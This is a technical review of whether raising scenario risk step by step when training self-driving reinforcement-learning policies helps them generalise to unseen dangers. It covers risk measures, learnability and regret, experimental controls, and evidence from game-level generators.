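# Raising risk step by step in the training of driving policies, and whether it helps them handle new dangerous situations

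## Driving policies, dangerous situations and the problem of generalisation

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a self-driving car observes into steering and acceleration. Researchers usually train these policies in simulation, where a crash does no harm, and the simulated traffic often replays recordings from real roads. These recordings contain very little danger, and a policy can drive through thousands of them without meeting a car that swerves into its path. Researchers therefore write programs that generate dangerous situations, and many increase the danger gradually during training. This is an example of a curriculum, a rule that changes what the policy trains on as training proceeds.

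The hope is that a policy trained this way will also cope with dangers it never trained on. This involves two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that training on danger helps at all, and the other is that raising the danger step by step helps more than mixing it in from the start.

### How a policy learns to drive

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Suppose the ego vehicle, the car that the policy controls, is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a two-lane road. A slower car in the next lane, travelling at 14 metres per second, cuts in ahead of it, leaving 18 metres between the bumpers. This is a simulated scenario, which consists of a road layout, the starting state of every road user, and how the other road users behave. An episode is one run through the scenario, which ends when the ego vehicle arrives, crashes or reaches a time limit.

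At every time step the policy receives an observation. In the simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) present in *MetaDrive*, this consists of 240 distance readings taken all around the car, out to 50 metres, together with the car's own speed, heading and steering and the relative positions of checkpoints along its route. The car that cuts in shows up only as a cluster of readings that suddenly shrink. This is less than the full state of the traffic, which *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes as one long vector holding the position, velocity and heading of every vehicle. From the observation the policy computes an action, an amount of steering and of acceleration or braking. The simulator then moves everything forward by one step and pays out a reward, which in MetaDrive is

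R = (metres gained along the lane) + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) + R_term

R_term is zero until the last step, when it becomes +10 for reaching the destination or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. The other two terms do not count at that step. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, and training aims to maximise its expected value. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the value used in MetaDrive, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

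Ignoring discounting and the speed term, a policy that crashes 100 metres short of the destination loses 100 points of progress reward and another 15 points of final reward. So the policy learns to avoid crashes mainly because a crash ends the episode. Another simulator, *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, 2024), by default gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with optional collision penalties.

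The policy is a neural network. A standard training algorithm such as PPO or SAC runs many episodes, estimates how to change the network's parameters to increase the expected return, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. The policy learns to brake in response to a cut-in by trial and error. In some episodes it happens to brake, those episodes have higher returns, and the algorithm makes braking a little more likely. This only works if cut-ins occur often enough during training.

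Much of this research uses the same few simulators and datasets. MetaDrive assembles road maps from random blocks or imports real ones, CARLA renders realistic streets for policies that drive from camera images, and GPUDrive runs more than a million simulation steps a second. Recordings of real driving come mostly from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset or nuScenes. The Waymo dataset has over 100,000 scenarios, with maps and the tracks of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, while nuScenes is a smaller collection of routine urban driving.

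### The generalisation problem, stated formally

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes generalisation with a family of environments indexed by a context. The context fixes everything that stays the same during an episode but may differ between episodes. For driving, the context is the scenario c, which covers the road, the weather and the rules the other drivers follow.

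Training draws scenarios from one distribution, p_train(c), and testing from another, p_test(c). Write R(π, train) and R(π, test) for the average return of policy π under each. The policy gets no further training on the test scenarios, which is what "zero-shot" means. The generalisation gap is then

GenGap(π) = R(π, train) − R(π, test)

A small gap between training and test performance can be misleading. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it performs equally badly everywhere. The gap may also be small because the test set is easier. Something similar happened in the MetaDrive experiments, where test performance was slightly above training performance once Li and colleagues trained on more than 100 recorded Waymo cases. They suspect this was because people had picked the test cases by hand, while the training cases were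 raw and some were invalid. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as an additional one. Driving evaluations also have to report both the share of episodes that end at the destination and the share that end in a crash, because a policy that brakes for everything will have few collisions and a small gap but will not get anywhere.

The survey also has a formal place for curricula. In what it calls the controllable-context version of the problem, the learning algorithm may change p_train(c) while training runs, as long as it draws only from the fixed set of training scenarios. A curriculum in this strict sense never adds a scenario. Most driving research does add them, by means of a scenario generator, a program or learned model that produces new ones. The training distribution at time t is then a mixture:

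p_t(c) = (1 − α_t) × p_recorded(c) + α_t × q_t(c)

Here q_t is the distribution of generated scenarios and α_t is their share of training. The formula separates three things a curriculum can change: which scenarios the policy meets (whatever q_t can produce), in what proportion (α_t), and in what order (how q_t and α_t vary with t). Suppose an experimenter raises the share and severity of generated danger over time and compares the result with a replay baseline, a policy trained only on recorded traffic. All three have changed, so a better score could be due to any of them. To isolate the effect of order, the experimenter needs to compare the policy with one trained on the same scenarios in the same total amounts, but in shuffled order.

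### Why recordings contain so little danger

Everyday driving is mostly safe, so datasets of it contain little danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes nuScenes as faithful to ordinary traffic but short of safety-critical events. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) adds a separate collection of accident videos to nuScenes because conventional datasets largely lack accident dynamics. An untrained policy crashes constantly even in calm traffic, but through its own mistakes. Recordings of everyday driving lack safety-critical scenarios, in which other road users create danger and a collision is likely unless the ego vehicle responds well.

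A small calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) collects challenging situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily life. Take 0.03% as the share of safety-critical scenarios in recorded traffic. This is probably generous, since a rare situation need not be a dangerous one. Uniform sampling, which draws every scenario with equal probability, then gives:

- in 1,000 recordings, the size of the Waymo training set in the MetaDrive experiments, 0.3 dangerous scenarios on average and a 74% chance of none at all;
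- in 10,000 recordings, three dangerous scenarios. If danger comes in ten equally common kinds and the cut-in is one of them, there is still a 74% chance that no recording contains a dangerous cut-in.

Actual crashes are far rarer. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a Waymo figure of one accident per 210,000 kilometres. A ten-second scenario at 54 km/h covers 150 metres, so that rate equals one accident in 1.4 million scenarios. A random sample of driving as large as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset would contain less than a tenth of an accident on average.

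Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous examples are scarce and that ordinary data also obscure the little signal they provide. Let Y be one sample's contribution to the gradient (the direction in which the algorithm will move the parameters), μ its average, and ρ the share of dangerous samples. Suppose that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average. The algorithm can then estimate μ either from all samples as they are or with the ordinary contributions set to zero, and both estimates are right on average. Suppose also that Y² is on average as large in ordinary samples as in dangerous ones. The variance per sample is then E[Y²] − μ² for the first method and ρE[Y²] − μ² for the second, so the first is at least 1/ρ times as large. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gives ρ = 10⁻⁶ as an example, which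 is close to the accident rate just worked out and makes 1/ρ a million.

The factor is an illustration rather than a measurement, because its two assumptions fit different stages of training. A freshly initialised network may well have gradients of similar size everywhere, but it also has plenty to learn from ordinary traffic, such as keeping to its lane. Only a network that already drives well learns almost nothing from calm scenes. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice, and the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. However, zeroing out the calm samples only removes noise. If one sample in a million is dangerous, 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 samples contain no danger, and the only remedy is to supply more dangerous samples.

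The problem grows as a policy improves, because a safer policy gets into fewer dangerous situations and has less to learn from. Liu and Feng argue in a 2022 preprint that training needs near misses, in which the car escapes, as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both rewards and penalties. If the policy always crashes in a scenario, the algorithm has little to compare.

### Measuring risk

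To raise risk gradually one has to measure it, and the field has no agreed scale. The usual starting point is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, give the formula for one car following another:

TTC = (x_L − x_F − l_L) ÷ (v_F − v_L)

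Here x is position and v is speed, the subscripts L and F refer to the leading and following cars, and l_L is the length of the leading car. The formula applies only while the following car is faster. In the cut-in above, the gap is 18 metres and the closing speed is 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds.

A second family of measures is based on how hard the ego vehicle must brake to avoid the crash. Assuming constant braking and no delay, the required deceleration is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The two measures do not always agree.

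| Version of the cut-in | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 36 m | 6 m/s | 6 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| As described above | 18 m | 6 m/s | 3 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| Severe | 6 m | 6 m/s | 1 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| A parked car pulls out, barely moving | 60 m | 20 m/s | 3 s | 3.3 m/s² |

A curriculum sorted by time to collision (TTC) would put the second and fourth rows at the same level, while one sorted by braking would make the fourth the hardest. If the other car cuts in 3 metres ahead at exactly the ego vehicle's speed, TTC is undefined and no braking is necessary, even though a crash would follow if the other driver braked lightly. Researchers have adjusted the measure in various ways. Time-exposed TTC counts how long the value stays below a threshold, modified TTC takes acceleration into account, and the proportion of stopping distance compares the distance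 available with the distance needed to stop.

Risk can also be measured by outcomes, such as the collision rate or how far the car strays off the road. The collision rate depends on the policy being tested. A policy may fail in the severe cut-in early in training and handle it safely a week later. A curriculum that raises risk according to time to collision can therefore select quite different scenarios from one that follows the policy's own failures.

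None of these numbers directly shows whether a scenario is solvable, meaning that some policy could get through it safely. If a car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs a gap of at least 2.25 metres to avoid a crash by braking when the closing speed is 6 m/s. With a smaller gap, only swerving could help, and only if the next lane is free. The measured risk keeps rising once a crash is unavoidable, but a policy can then learn nothing from the scenario about how to avoid it. Ordinary recordings have a similar problem. About 2% of the goals in GPUDrive's Waymo scenarios are unreachable because of mistakes such as a car-park exit labelled as a solid road edge.

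### What a scenario generator changes

Ding and colleagues treat scenario generation as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find a distribution over scenarios that maximises the driving system's average risk, by some chosen measure. They sort the methods by the information each one uses.

Data-driven methods work from recordings alone. They replay a recorded lane change, perturb it at random so that the gap shrinks, or fit a generative model to many recordings and sample new ones. The results tend to look like real traffic, but recordings contain few dangerous situations, which limits replay in particular. Adversarial methods generate situations based on how the ego vehicle drives. They search for starting positions and speeds that cause a crash, or train an adversary, a simulated road user whose behaviour is chosen to make the driving policy fail. These methods find dangerous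 situations efficiently, but they tend to produce behaviour that breaks basic traffic rules, and an adversary trained against one policy may miss a vehicle whose policy takes a different line through the junction. Knowledge-based methods rely on rules. An engineer scripts a cut-in with adjustable gap and speed, or forbids a search from letting cars overlap or drive against the lane direction. Scripts are less varied but easy to control, and a curriculum needs that control to set the severity of a cut-in. Many systems combine these approaches.

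Every method affects learning by changing the training distribution. A generator may widen that distribution, adding short gaps to the long ones already there, or shift it, replacing ordinary traffic with something else. The MetaDrive experiments illustrate the difference, although they concern road maps and ordinary traffic rather than danger. Li and colleagues first trained policies on varying numbers of procedurally generated scenes and tested them on held-out scenes from the same generator. With one training map, policies succeeded far more often on the training scenes than on the held-out ones. As the number of maps grew, test success rose until it matched training success. They then tested policies from this experiment on recorded Waymo scenarios, where training on more generated maps brought no improvement. Finally, they fixed the training set at 100 scenarios and varied the share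 of real ones from none to all. Success on real test scenarios rose with that share.

So more variety helped when the test came from the same source as the training data, but not when it came from elsewhere. Generated dangerous scenarios could have the same limitation. Training on a thousand cut-ins by an adversary with one characteristic style may prepare a policy for more cut-ins in that style and little else. Ding and colleagues raise another concern, that adversarial scenarios usually represent worst cases and that training against them can produce a policy that is robust but too conservative.

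In the closing discussion of the same survey, Ding and colleagues give an early statement of the idea this report examines. They suggest that training with gradually increasing risk levels, as a curriculum, may help driving systems generalise to more types of safety-critical scenario, but they offer this as a direction for research and report no experiment. In support, they cite Kirk and colleagues, who list environment generation among the ways to make training more like testing and note that it often amounts to an automatic curriculum when the distribution changes as the policy learns. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason in *CurricuVLM*. A fixed set of generated dangers becomes less useful during training, because scenarios that challenge a policy at first no longer test it once it has improved.

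### Degrees of novelty in a test

A danger that a policy never trained on can be new in several ways. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues classify tests by where they lie relative to the training set. Suppose a policy trains on cut-ins with gaps of 10 to 40 metres, always at a closing speed of 6 metres per second, and on others with closing speeds of 2 to 10 metres per second, always at a gap of 30 metres. A test at 20 metres and 6 metres per second is interpolation. A test at 25 metres and 8 metres per second combines values that the policy has met only separately, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test at 5 metres is extrapolation, and they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle values entirely outside the training range. By this standard, if a curriculum raises severity to the level used in the test, the test does not show extrapolation in severity,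 and any novelty must lie in another feature of the situations.

Real scenarios vary in too many ways for such a map, so driving experiments use coarser steps. The mildest test uses new scenarios from the generator that supplied the training data. This rules out memorisation, but a policy can still pass by learning how one adversary behaves. Testing with a different generator checks for that. Testing on a new dataset also changes the roads and the local style of driving. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and Feng, 2023) made this step practical by converting recordings from Waymo, nuScenes, Lyft, Argoverse and nuPlan into one format, so a policy trained on one dataset can run on another.

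Real crashes and near misses are the most demanding material for testing a driving policy. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) contains 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions filmed from moving cars, but such footage is hard to use for this purpose. It generally comes without a map or measured positions, so *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses an automatic labelling procedure to estimate the path of the filming car in its accident videos. A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the policy had braked half a second earlier than the real driver did. *WOD-E2E* deals with this by scoring the policy's proposed path against human ratings. This is an open-loop test, in which the policy's choices have no consequences. Finding out whether the car would have crashed takes a closed-loop test, in which its actions change what the other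 road users do next, and for dangerous situations that again means simulated traffic. A compromise is to start from real scenes and generate the danger, as *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* does by building crashes and near-crashes on top of nuScenes.

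## Why raising the risk gradually is expected to help

Researchers give four main reasons for raising risk gradually. First, a policy learns most from moderately difficult scenarios. Second, solving easy scenarios gives it a good starting point for hard ones. Third, severe danger early in training can teach it to stop driving altogether. Fourth, generated dangerous scenarios expose it to situations missing from recorded traffic. Only the fourth reason directly concerns dangers the policy has never met, while the others mainly concern how quickly and reliably it learns from its training scenarios.

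### Learning from mixed results

Score a run through a scenario as X = 1 if the policy gets through safely and X = 0 if it fails, and let p be its success rate. The average of X is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of X² is also p, and the variance of the outcome is

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a policy passes a scenario with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is the scenario's learnability. It is zero if the policy always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Variance matters because a typical reinforcement learning algorithm scales each update by the difference between a run's return and the expected return. If the return X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, that difference is X − p, and its average square is p(1 − p).

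Suppose a policy passes a mild cut-in 98% of the time, a moderate one 50% and a severe one 2%. Their learnability scores (success rate times failure rate) are 0.0196, 0.25 and 0.0196, so the moderate cut-in scores about 13 times as high as either of the others. The chance that ten runs all have the same outcome is 82% for the mild or the severe cut-in, but 0.2% for the moderate one. If further training raises the success rates to 99.9%, 95% and 50%, the scores become 0.001, 0.048 and 0.25. The severe cut-in, from which the policy could learn almost nothing before, is now the most useful of the three for training. A rising schedule is meant to keep training on the situations with the highest learnability as the policy improves.

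Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reach almost the same score from the learning rule itself. In their simplest setting the policy picks one of two actions. One never reaches the goal, and the other reaches it with probability p*, which is therefore the best achievable success rate. Under a basic policy-gradient rule the policy changes only after a success, which happens with probability p. The size of the change is proportional to the probability it still gives to the wrong action, 1 − p/p*. Expected progress per run is then

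2η × p × (1 − p/p*)

where η is the learning rate. With p* = 1 this is learnability times a constant. However, the derivation assumes that practice on one task changes nothing about the policy's behaviour on any other. It identifies the scenario on which the policy will improve fastest, but excludes transfer to new scenarios from the outset.

A uniform mix of the three cut-ins would also include the useful moderate one, but the mix has an average learnability of only 0.096 at the start. Concentrating on the moderate cut-in therefore gives about 2.6 times as much signal per run, and this kind of selection can make training much faster. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) found that choosing adaptively among 1,000 recorded scenarios, without adding new ones, brought a policy to 99% success on test scenarios a billion steps sooner than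 uniform sampling did.

Learnability also leaves out part of the training signal. MetaDrive's reward is higher for a run that crashes late than for one that crashes early, so a policy can learn something even from a scenario it always fails.

### A warm start

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gives the best-known version of the warm-start argument. It compares a curriculum to a continuation method, a technique for minimising a function with many local minima, where a search can get stuck above the lowest point. The method uses a family of cost functions C_λ(θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. C_0 is a heavily smoothed version of the real target, C_1, and is easy to minimise. The search minimises C_0 first, then raises λ from 0 to 1 in small steps, keeping θ at a local minimum of C_λ throughout. It may then reach a low minimum of C_1 that a search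 from a random start would have missed.

In a curriculum, a changing training distribution takes the place of the smoothing:

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) × P(z)

Here P is the target distribution and W_λ(z) is a weight between 0 and 1 on example z. Bengio and colleagues require that the weights never fall as λ rises, that the distribution becomes more varied (its entropy grows), and that every weight ends at 1, so that training finishes on the target distribution. A driving schedule that replaces mild cut-ins with severe ones is not a curriculum in this sense, because it lowers the weight on the mild ones.

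Their main test used drawings of shapes. A network with three hidden layers trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all kinds. Over 20 random seeds, test error was lowest when the network spent half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra data alone cannot explain the result. But the test images came from the same distribution as the second stage of training, so the test shows improvement on new examples of a familiar kind, which is a much weaker result than coping with an unfamiliar kind. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, add a theoretical reason for modest expectations. An ideal curriculum changes the optimization landscape but, under mild conditions, leaves the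 global minimum where it was.

A warm start has a further advantage in reinforcement learning, because a policy has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor where the policy moves either forward or back at each step. If the goal is 20 steps away, a policy that moves at random walks straight to it about once in a million attempts. If training also includes easier tasks, with goals at every distance from 1 to 19 steps, a policy that has mastered the 19-step task only has to follow its usual route and then take one more step. With the amount of random exploration in the paper's analysis, this happens once in 420 attempts.

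Their theorem, however, supports variety more than order. In each round, the algorithm they study attempts every task, without sorting them, using policies it has learned on all of them. If the tasks are diverse enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially. This procedure implicitly contains any ordered curriculum over those tasks, so most of the benefit comes from including the easy tasks, and ordering them correctly saves some of the remaining effort.

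Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a gain from learning tasks in sequence in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*. Their bound on the training needed for the final task is polynomial in the number of states, whereas the earlier bound for starting from scratch was exponential. The proof requires neighbouring tasks to be very similar and to differ only in their rewards, so the world must respond to actions in the same way in every task. A more aggressive driver in the next lane changes how the world responds, so the theorem does not cover rising risk in traffic.

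### How early danger can teach a policy to stop

A small model shows how severe danger can spoil training. Give the policy a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a crash and 0 for standing still. Let s be its success rate in ordinary traffic and α the share of severe scenarios, in all of which it crashes if it drives on. Assume that nobody hits a stationary car. The expected return from driving on is

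(1 − α)(2s − 1) − α

When 40% of scenarios are severe, an inexperienced policy with s = 0.7 earns −0.16 on average by driving, so it does better by standing still. A more experienced policy with s = 0.95 earns +0.14, so it has a reason to keep driving. Once a policy has learned to stand still, it rarely encounters the situations that could teach it to evade danger. Introducing the same share of severe scenarios later, when the policy is more experienced, avoids this problem.

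The strength of the effect depends on the reward. In MetaDrive, a car that drives 50 metres and then crashes still earns about 45 points, far more than one that never moves.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, gradually raise both the intensity and the frequency of attacks to keep training stable, so that the policy does not learn to handle attacks but fail in normal driving. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that when a crash is unavoidable, the policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, gets no useful gradient and becomes overly cautious. But if the penalty were exactly the same for every action, it could not favour caution either. Caution improves the policy's return when stopping prevents or delays a crash that driving on would cause.

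The stability argument supports limiting danger while the policy is weak, but it is not enough to establish that risk should rise steadily. Keeping the share of dangerous scenarios low and constant might also limit danger, as might removing the impossible scenarios.

### Coverage, and the skills it depends on

A policy trained only on calm recordings has never had to respond to a car that cuts in 6 metres ahead, so it has to extrapolate from ordinary driving. Adding generated dangerous scenarios to its training lets it practise such responses. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, a policy trained on recordings alone crashed in 40.3% of adversarial test scenarios, against 35.8% for one whose training included generated attacks. This is evidence that including dangerous scenarios helps, but it doesn't show whether their order matters, because the two policies trained on different scenarios.

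A policy that faces severe cut-ins from the start of training gets the same coverage as one trained with gradually rising risk, provided it learns from them. Order affects coverage mainly when the scenario generator responds to the policy. Early in training, an adversarial generator can succeed by exploiting basic mistakes, so subtler attacks may not appear until the policy is competent.

The learning-signal, warm-start and stability arguments can still apply to unseen dangers, but indirectly. With a fixed training budget, a policy that learns faster will be a better driver at the end, and a better driver may do better everywhere. Expecting a further benefit requires assuming that the policy reuses skills learned at lower risk when the risk is higher. This is often plausible for cut-ins, because a smaller gap calls for the same manoeuvre with harder braking. But when the gap is too small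 for braking alone, the car has to swerve, and a well-practised habit of braking in a straight line could interfere with swerving.

Training tasks can be chosen so that what a policy learns on them is useful in other tasks. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) describes a method that selects tasks by how learnable they are and how strongly they correlate with learnable tasks from the target distribution. The method requires knowing that distribution, which is not possible when the danger is unforeseen.

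### Why failure rate is a poor guide

If generated danger is useful, it is tempting to look for the scenarios that the policy fails most often. The trouble is that an impossible scenario has the highest failure rate of all. Regret avoids this by comparing the policy with what is achievable:

Regret(π, c) = (best return any policy can achieve on scenario c) − (return of π on c)

With pass/fail outcomes, regret is p* − p, where p is the policy's success rate and p* is the best achievable success rate. On an impossible scenario both rates are zero, so regret is zero too. The table compares failure rate, regret and learnability with the score that Tzannetos and colleagues use, p(p* − p), which is regret times the success rate.

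| Scenario | p | p* | Failure rate | Regret | p(1 − p) | p(p* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cut-in | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moderate cut-in | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Severe but solvable cut-in | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unavoidable crash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash unavoidable half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

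The severe cut-in ranks first by regret because there is so much left to gain, but low by learnability because the policy hardly ever succeeds and so has little to build on. The bottom row shows a weakness of learnability. If another driver's random choice decides the outcome, results vary but the policy cannot improve them. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts its learnability method to deterministic settings.

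*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to choose the mazes a policy trains on. A second agent trains alongside the policy, and the adversary that designs the mazes is rewarded for regret, measured as the second agent's return minus the policy's. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the policy's return tends to design mazes whose goals can't be reached, but with this method it gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve. As the policy learns to solve the simple mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones that the second agent can still solve, so difficulty rises without a fixed timetable.

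Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best policy for every scenario, so practical methods have to estimate it. Rutherford and colleagues tested failure rate as a simple substitute in simulated robot navigation. Selecting levels by failure rate worked well when they sampled only solvable levels, but badly when the sample could include impossible ones.

### Objections to a rising schedule

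The most obvious problem is forgetting. One network handles both calm and dangerous traffic, and updates for one can undo what it learned about the other. If the share of generated dangerous situations rises to 90%, only a tenth of the training is left to maintain ordinary driving. A curriculum as Bengio and colleagues define it gives some protection because easy examples keep their weight to the end, but a schedule that discards those examples loses that protection.

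A rising schedule also does nothing to stop a policy from overfitting to one generator's style of attack. If a short burst of speed precedes every cut-in, more severe attacks only give the policy more practice at recognising that cue. The entropy condition is a useful check here, because a schedule that narrows towards the most violent cut-ins makes training less varied as well as more dangerous, and so prepares the policy poorly for other kinds of danger.

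The best-supported objection is that a risk scale may not match how hard situations are for the policy, so difficulty can still change erratically when a schedule raises risk smoothly. Images have something like a natural order of difficulty. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared six ways of scoring it and found that they largely agreed. Driving has no such consensus, as the conflict between time to collision and required braking shows. Mei and colleagues compared selecting scenarios by predefined measures of complexity and risk with selecting at random from the same solvable scenarios. In normal traffic the crash rates were almost identical (14.7% and 14.8%), but the policy trained on scenarios selected by these measures completed less of its routes (74.5% against 77.8%). In adversarial traffic it did slightly worse on both counts.

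### Controls that isolate the effect of order

Whether an experiment can separate order from content and proportion depends on the alternative it includes.

| A rising schedule compared with | What differs |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | Content, proportion and order |
| The same generator at a constant share, with its full range of severity | Order, and proportion unless the totals match |
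| The same scenarios in the same amounts, shuffled | Order |
| The same scenarios, most severe first | Direction of the order |

Wu and colleagues' experiment on image recognition is a good example of this kind. They enlarged the training set over time according to 180 schedules and tested each schedule with images added easiest first, hardest first and in random order, using three seeds for each combination. The random order separates the effect of a growing training set from the effect of order. They also ran standard training 540 times and took the best of 180 groups of three. This gave the baseline the same number of tries, which matters because the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

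With a normal training time of 35,200 steps, all three orders did about equally well, and none significantly beat standard training. Starting with easy images helped when Wu and colleagues cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, and when they added errors to the labels. The result for short training fits the view that order mainly speeds up learning. But image recognition has no exploration problem, so order could matter more in driving.

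Severe driving scenarios end early in a crash, so two policies can run the same number of scenarios and get very different amounts of experience. A fair comparison gives both policies the same number of simulation steps and reports how many scenarios each one ran. It should also count the computing time spent choosing scenarios. Rutherford and colleagues' method needs extra runs to estimate success rates, so in two of their four test domains they gave it fewer policy updates to keep its total computing time equal to that of a competing method.

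If the generator adapts to the policy, the shuffled control has to replay saved scenarios that were tailored to a different policy at a different stage. It therefore removes the match between scenario and policy as well as the order. Adding a most-severe-first version helps show whether the direction of the sequence matters. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points to another possible confound, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which carry over when the curriculum moves to a new stage. Few experiments separate this effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

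A comparison needs several random seeds, because the same method can produce noticeably different drivers. Suppose crash rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is typical of the figures Mei and colleagues report for normal traffic. Twice the standard error of the difference is then 3.3 points with three seeds per method and 1.8 points with ten. A two-point advantage for a rising schedule would therefore mean little with three seeds but would deserve some attention with ten.

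## Evidence from video games and simulated mazes

Much of the case for raising risk gradually comes from experiments in video games and simulated mazes. A program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs (a level is the counterpart of a driving scenario), so researchers can test a policy on levels it has never played. Early results were encouraging, but later work found that curricula help less consistently than those results suggested, and that part of the benefit came from which levels a policy trained on.

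### Difficulty that follows wins and losses

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four arcade-style games, each with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal. In Zelda, the player must find a key and leave a maze while fending off enemies. In Solarfox and Boulderdash, the player collects gems under threat from bullets or falling boulders. A higher setting adds hazards or gems and complicates the layout, and in Frogs and Boulderdash it also enlarges the playing area.

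Training started at difficulty 0. Each win raised the setting by 0.01 and each loss lowered it by 0.01. If the policy wins with probability p, the expected change after a game is

0.01 × p − 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.01 × (2p − 1)

This is zero when p is 0.5, so the rule tends to keep the policy at the difficulty where it wins half its games. Learnability also peaks there. The comparison policies trained at difficulty 1 throughout. Justesen and colleagues tested both kinds of policy on 30 new generated levels at the highest difficulty and on five levels designed by people. The table gives average scores, which in Frogs are the share of games won.

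| Game | Hardest generated levels, adaptive | Hardest generated levels, fixed | Human-designed levels, adaptive | Human-designed levels, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Zelda | 4.51 | 4.38 | 2.41 | 1.39 |
| Solarfox | 21.4 | 32.4 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Boulderdash | 4.9 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

Frogs is the game where raising the difficulty step by step worked. A policy trained only at full difficulty hardly ever reaches the goal, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Easy levels are small enough for it to reach the goal by luck.

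In Boulderdash the difficulty stalled at about 0.2, probably because enemies and boulders killed the policy as soon as the generator introduced them. The policy therefore trained only on easy levels, and on the human-designed ones it scored slightly less than a player pressing buttons at random (1.8 against 2.0). If a curriculum raises the difficulty only when the policy succeeds, the policy may never train on the dangers it is supposed to learn to handle. The Solarfox result suggests the same but is weaker evidence, because it compares three adaptive runs with a single fixed one.

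Even in Frogs, the adaptive policy won no games on the five human-designed levels. One of those levels has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the policy failed on the other four.

The experiment also does not show whether the order of difficulties mattered, because the adaptive policies trained on easy levels that the fixed ones never saw. In Zelda, policies trained at a constant difficulty of 0.5 scored 4.00 on the hardest generated levels after 60 million steps, against 3.56 for constant maximum difficulty and 4.28 for the adaptive rule. Training at a constant difficulty of 0.5 therefore gave more than half of the adaptive rule's advantage over constant maximum difficulty. No group trained on the full range of difficulties in random order, which would have isolated the effect of a gradual rise.

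### How much variety can do without a teacher

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of variety on a larger scale. They trained policies on the 16 games of their Procgen benchmark, which have procedurally generated levels, and tested them on new levels. Each policy trained for 200 million steps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones.

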